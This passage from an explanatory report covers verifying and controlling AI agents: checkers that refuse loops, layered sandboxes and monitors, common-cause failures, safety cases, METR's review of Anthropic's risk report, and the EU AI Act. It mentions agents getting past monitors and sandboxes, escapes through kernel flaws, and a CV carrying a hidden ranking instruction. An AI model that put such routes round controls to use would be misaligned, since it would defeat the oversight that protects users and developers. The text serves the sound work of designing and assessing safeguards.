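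Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out proofs that an interaction is both compliant and above that complexity, while a verifier only has to prove compliance. Suppose a car's policy is never to command a speed above 50 km/h. The input might include an enormously complex camera image. The verifier can't prove that the image is complex, but it can still certify every compliant command by checking that the commanded speed is at most 50 km/h.

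The theorem also doesn't affect Hasan's practical recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each output. That recommendation only works when the theory can prove that the output complies.

### A checker that refuses loops

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is right about every program. A checker can still always finish and never approve an unsafe program, if it sometimes rejects safe ones.

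Suppose the shop lets its agent write small programs that handle refunds, and the specification is that no single refund may exceed $100. The programs may add, subtract and compare whole numbers of cents, choose between alternatives and request refunds. They may not contain loops or call other programs. The checker works in three steps:

1. Refuse any program that contains a loop or a call to another program.
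2. List every path through the program. Without loops, there are finitely many, and each one ends.
3. For each path, use a solver like Progent's to determine whether any input could lead to a refund above $100. If so, refuse the program.

| Program | Could a single refund exceed $100? | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | No | Accept |
| Refund the requested amount if it is $100 or less | No | Accept |
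| Refund the requested amount | Yes | Refuse |
| Repeat three times: refund $10 | No | Refuse, because of the loop |
| Run Q, then refund $3,000 | Only if Q stops | Refuse, because of the call |

The checker is wrong only about the program that refunds $10 three times. The agent can get the same result by writing out the refund three times without a loop, which the checker will accept. If the checker and the software that runs the programs work correctly, the checker will refuse any program that breaks the rule, even if a hostile agent wrote it.

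The construction behind Rice's theorem doesn't work here because a program in this class can't run an arbitrary program Q. The checker can still be slow, since a program with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has more than a billion paths.

Linux uses a checker of this kind, called the eBPF verifier, for small programs that run inside the kernel. As Pérez-Acle notes, it accepts only programs it can prove safe. Early versions rejected all loops, but since 2019 the verifier has accepted loops it can show will end.

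Cruder checks reject more safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on tiny systems, using a check that rejected any system containing the forbidden operation, even if that operation could never run. The check accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Other controls avoid the theorem because they don't require judging the AI. Moon and Varshney's proof, for example, treats the AI as an arbitrary source of actions, but it covers only one framework.

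### Could a useful general AI be checkable?

The remaining dispute is whether an AI can be both general enough to be useful and restricted enough to check. Alfonseca and colleagues think restricted programs couldn't help with the problems people would want a superintelligence to work on, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They argue that such problems require a general programming language and the state of the world as input. CSER replies that these problems aren't arbitrary, so engineers could in principle build an AI that surpasses people without letting it run arbitrary programs.

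Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems and conjectures about such limits. They conclude that a 100% guarantee of safety is impossible, partly because of results like Rice's and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The second reason applies even to the refund checker, since a faulty processor could break its guarantee. But they consider probabilistic guarantees attainable and acknowledge that some of the theorems depend on narrow or hidden assumptions. One proof by Yampolskiy that AI is uncontrollable would also show that people can't control themselves.

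*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that an AI can't be both fully general and certifiably safe over time. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can, in principle, verify one fixed, finite system. But a general AI would modify itself, and no algorithm can determine for every system whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour stops changing.

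That inference is too strong. Suppose the shop's agent rewrites itself every night but can't alter the monitor that limits refunds to $500 a day. The whole system's behaviour keeps changing, but the proof about the monitor still holds. Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions a sacrifice of generality, so the disagreement is partly about what "general" means.

By contrast, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also want every such system to be guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network already stops, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If its inputs have a fixed size, a computer could in principle test them all, but in practice there are far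 too many. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a safe default, though someone still has to specify which outputs are acceptable.

Even if a program always stops, it may be impossible to check whether it follows a rule for infinitely many possible inputs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that receives a number n, runs Q for n steps, and outputs 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, but it outputs 0 for every n only if Q never stops, so a general method for checking the rule "always output 0" would again solve the halting problem. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, but the same difficulty can return when it writes and runs programs in an ordinary programming language.

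People may not need to check a general AI itself if they act only on outputs they can check, as the guaranteed safe AI proposal suggests. In an epidemic, a simple checker could confirm that an AI's vaccine delivery plan stays within budget and sends no clinic more doses than it can refrigerate, but it couldn't confirm that the plan would save lives.

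## How are controls combined, and how can anyone judge whether they suffice?

Any control can fail, so engineers usually place several between a system and the harm they want to prevent, an approach called defence in depth. If an agent gets past its monitor, the sandbox may still contain it. If the sandbox fails too, a firewall on the wider network may keep the agent from reaching anyone else. OpenAI added a second set of network controls after its agents reached Hugging Face.

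Controls provide depth only if each can stop the same harm when the others fail. The coding assistant's file limits and network limits each fail without the other, so together they form a single layer.

### How much does a second layer help?

Suppose two layers each fail to stop a dangerous action once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts.

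But one event can defeat several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 airliner broke apart in flight and disabled all three hydraulic systems, although each was supposed to work without the others.

Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that defeats both layers. This happens once in 1,000 attempts. Each layer also fails independently in 9 attempts out of 1,000, so the probability that both fail is about

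0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081,

or roughly once in 900 attempts. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of these failures, so a third layer with the same weakness would hardly help:

| Number of layers | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

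Removing the shared cause would help far more, since two layers would then fail together only about once in 12,000 attempts.

The difference matters most when an agent keeps trying. If earlier failures don't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds, an agent that tries 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of getting past two independent layers, but a 66% chance if the layers share a cause of failure in this way.

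Different controls on an AI system can fail for the same reason. Containers on one machine depend on the same kernel. In the customer-service tests by Sah and colleagues, the verifier was the same language model as the agent it checked, so it could have the same blind spots. Two monitors can also share a specification. If separate teams build them from the rule "No refund may exceed $100", both will let the shop's agent issue a $3,000 gift voucher.

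Using separate teams doesn't guarantee independent failures, even when the specification is right. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program. Each version was very reliable over a million tests, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

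For AI controls, nobody knows whether the fraction of failures with a shared cause is a hundredth, a tenth or a half. Manufacturers of valves and pumps can estimate it from years of records, but AI agents have a short history and keep changing. Attackers also look for inputs that defeat every layer, so failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide. Designers can still reduce shared causes by combining different mechanisms, as Simplex does, and running them on separate machines. However, each added layer can also block useful work.

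### Writing down what each control depends on

Shared causes of failure are easier to find if developers record what each control needs to work. Manheim and Homewood propose a form that developers fill in for each method of control or oversight. The form covers the method's feasibility conditions, which are the assumptions that make it workable, and its risks, which come from a risk register, a list the developer should already have compiled.

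The table fills in the form for two of the coding assistant's controls, assuming that both run on the programmer's own computer:

| Field | Request monitor | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Software checks each file or package request against an allowlist | An isolated environment contains only the project folder, and a proxy allows connections only to one package registry |
| Timing and type | Set in advance, technical control | Set in advance, technical control |
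| Risks addressed | The assistant requests a change outside the project or a package from an unapproved source | Code in a package changes other files or sends data elsewhere |
| Human involvement | A person writes the allowlist but doesn't approve each request | A person configures the sandbox but doesn't approve each connection |
| Feasibility conditions | Every relevant effect begins as a request, and the operating system is sound | The operating system is sound, and the registry offers no route to other sites |
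| Failure modes | Code in a package acts without making a request | A kernel flaw lets code out, or the registry passes data on |
| Review plan | Check the rules whenever the assistant gains a new action | Test for ways out before using a new model or changing a connection |

Both controls depend on the same operating system, so a kernel flaw like Copy Fail could defeat both. Running the assistant in a virtual machine, with the proxy outside it, would reduce this risk. Neither control stops the assistant from deleting the project itself. A backup would limit the damage, but only after the deletion, so Manheim and Homewood would class it as oversight.

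They want developers to plan these methods while deciding what the system is for, and to review them whenever its use changes. For cases with no better measure, they suggest multiplying the coverage, detection and remediation rates. Suppose the shop's staff review 90% of refunds, recognise 80% of the wrong ones they see and recover the money in half of those cases. The staff then correct 36% of the wrong refunds (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36).

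Manheim and Homewood also grade developers on a five-level scale, adapted from one by Microsoft. At Level 1, teams don't define the risks they face, and Manheim and Homewood regard any controls they have as "safety-washing", or false reassurance. At Level 5, teams publish their risks and safeguards before even internal use, and keep watching for new risks. The scale measures how well a team manages risk, so even a Level 5 team could have an undiscovered hole in its sandbox.

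### Safety cases

A completed form explains how a control is meant to work, but someone still has to argue that the control is good enough. Manheim and Homewood place this duty on the developer or the organisation that deploys the system. One way to meet it is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

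A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. Suppose a company wants to show that its coding assistant won't disclose confidential files while working on public software projects:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox contains no confidential files or passwords | An automatic search before each session | A password left in a settings file |
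| Code in the sandbox can't reach the company's other files | Known flaws repaired, and supervised attempts to escape | An escape through the kernel |
| No permitted service gives access to those files | A map of everything each service can contact | A package server with access to the company's internal network |

OpenAI's sandbox would have failed a similar test because its package service had an internet connection. The first claim also depends on the stated use. It would become false if employees began using the assistant on private customer projects, even if nobody changed the sandbox.

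The argument works only if all three claims are true. If the company is 90% confident in each and its doubts are independent, it should be about 73% confident in the argument as a whole. With defence in depth, by contrast, one layer that holds is enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. One part presents its argument about the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a series of numbered claims. Some claims are about the models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are about safeguards, including sandboxes and classifiers that block actions.

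Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. Its overall argument therefore depends heavily on the separate claim that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding the system safe, and may overlook the same problem in both the system and the argument. Outside reviewers can help. In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

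Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

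The review therefore offers little reassurance about the controls. A weak safeguard may be enough for a model too limited to cause a catastrophe, but could be inadequate for the next model. AISI had a similar problem when it kept an internet connection that it had judged acceptable for earlier models.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's argument and evidence but did not independently test its sandboxes or monitors. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

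METR had much more access for a later project on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can therefore see METR's main conclusions but can't check much of the evidence behind them.

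Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet audit AI safety in the usual sense. She points out that companies seldom make standardised claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

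This objection applies more strongly to claims about a model's intentions than to claims about technical controls. "This sandbox has no route to the internet" is definite enough that a reviewer with access could look for a counterexample. Companies could make many such statements now and state the conditions under which they hold. Finding a counterexample would refute the statement, though a failed search wouldn't prove it, as Anderson warned about teams that try to break into systems.

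### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These requirements don't apply yet, because an amending law postponed them by 16 months for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and by 12 months for AI in certain regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for the regulated products, and adds that the risk-management duties for Annex III systems have not changed.

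Article 9 requires the company that provides a system to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and add controls for risks it can't eliminate. The company must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and continue managing the risks throughout the system's life. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or which controls would achieve it.

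Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but doesn't require them. It also requires systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model err.

Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in her CV that tells a recruitment system to rank her first. The Act requires the provider to deal with this risk appropriately, but it doesn't say whether to use a filter, a design like CaMeL or something else. Prescribing a method wouldn't guarantee an appropriate result, because no filter catches every such instruction and CaMeL doesn't stop hostile text from distorting a model's assessment of a document.

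Leaving the method open has an advantage, since a law that named the best filter of 2024 would already be out of date. The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, and presumes that a system that follows them meets the requirements they cover. Manheim and Homewood make a related criticism of the Act's rules on human oversight, which assume that oversight works but leave standards bodies to define it.

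Many agents fall outside these two articles. An ordinary coding assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act, even though it can delete a company's data. Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't prescribe particular technical controls for this either.

The amendment also changed how the EU regulates AI in machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, applying the AI Act and the machinery regulation together could have created overlapping duties, so legislators moved machinery to sector-specific rules. The safety requirements for an industrial robot are therefore mainly in the machinery regulation.

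### Functional safety standards

Engineers who build safety systems for machines often work to numerical targets. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a system responding correctly, such as a sensor that stops a saw when someone reaches towards the blade. The main general standard for it, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that operates only occasionally, Level 2 allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000, and Level 3 allows between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

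Two independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together once in 10,000, which is at the most demanding end of Level 3. If a tenth of their failures shared a cause, they would reach only Level 2. IEC 61508 therefore requires engineers to account for common-cause failures, and also sets requirements for how they design and develop the system.

Engineers can measure how often a relay fails, but they have no comparable figure for a language model under attack. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, addresses part of this problem by dividing AI technology into three classes:

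- Class I: engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would make it acceptable.
- Class III: engineers can't yet identify methods that would be sufficient.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC began work on TS 22440 to provide requirements. TR 5469 also covers conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. Engineers can then set a failure target for the part that stops the machine, as in Simplex, without having to establish one for the AI.
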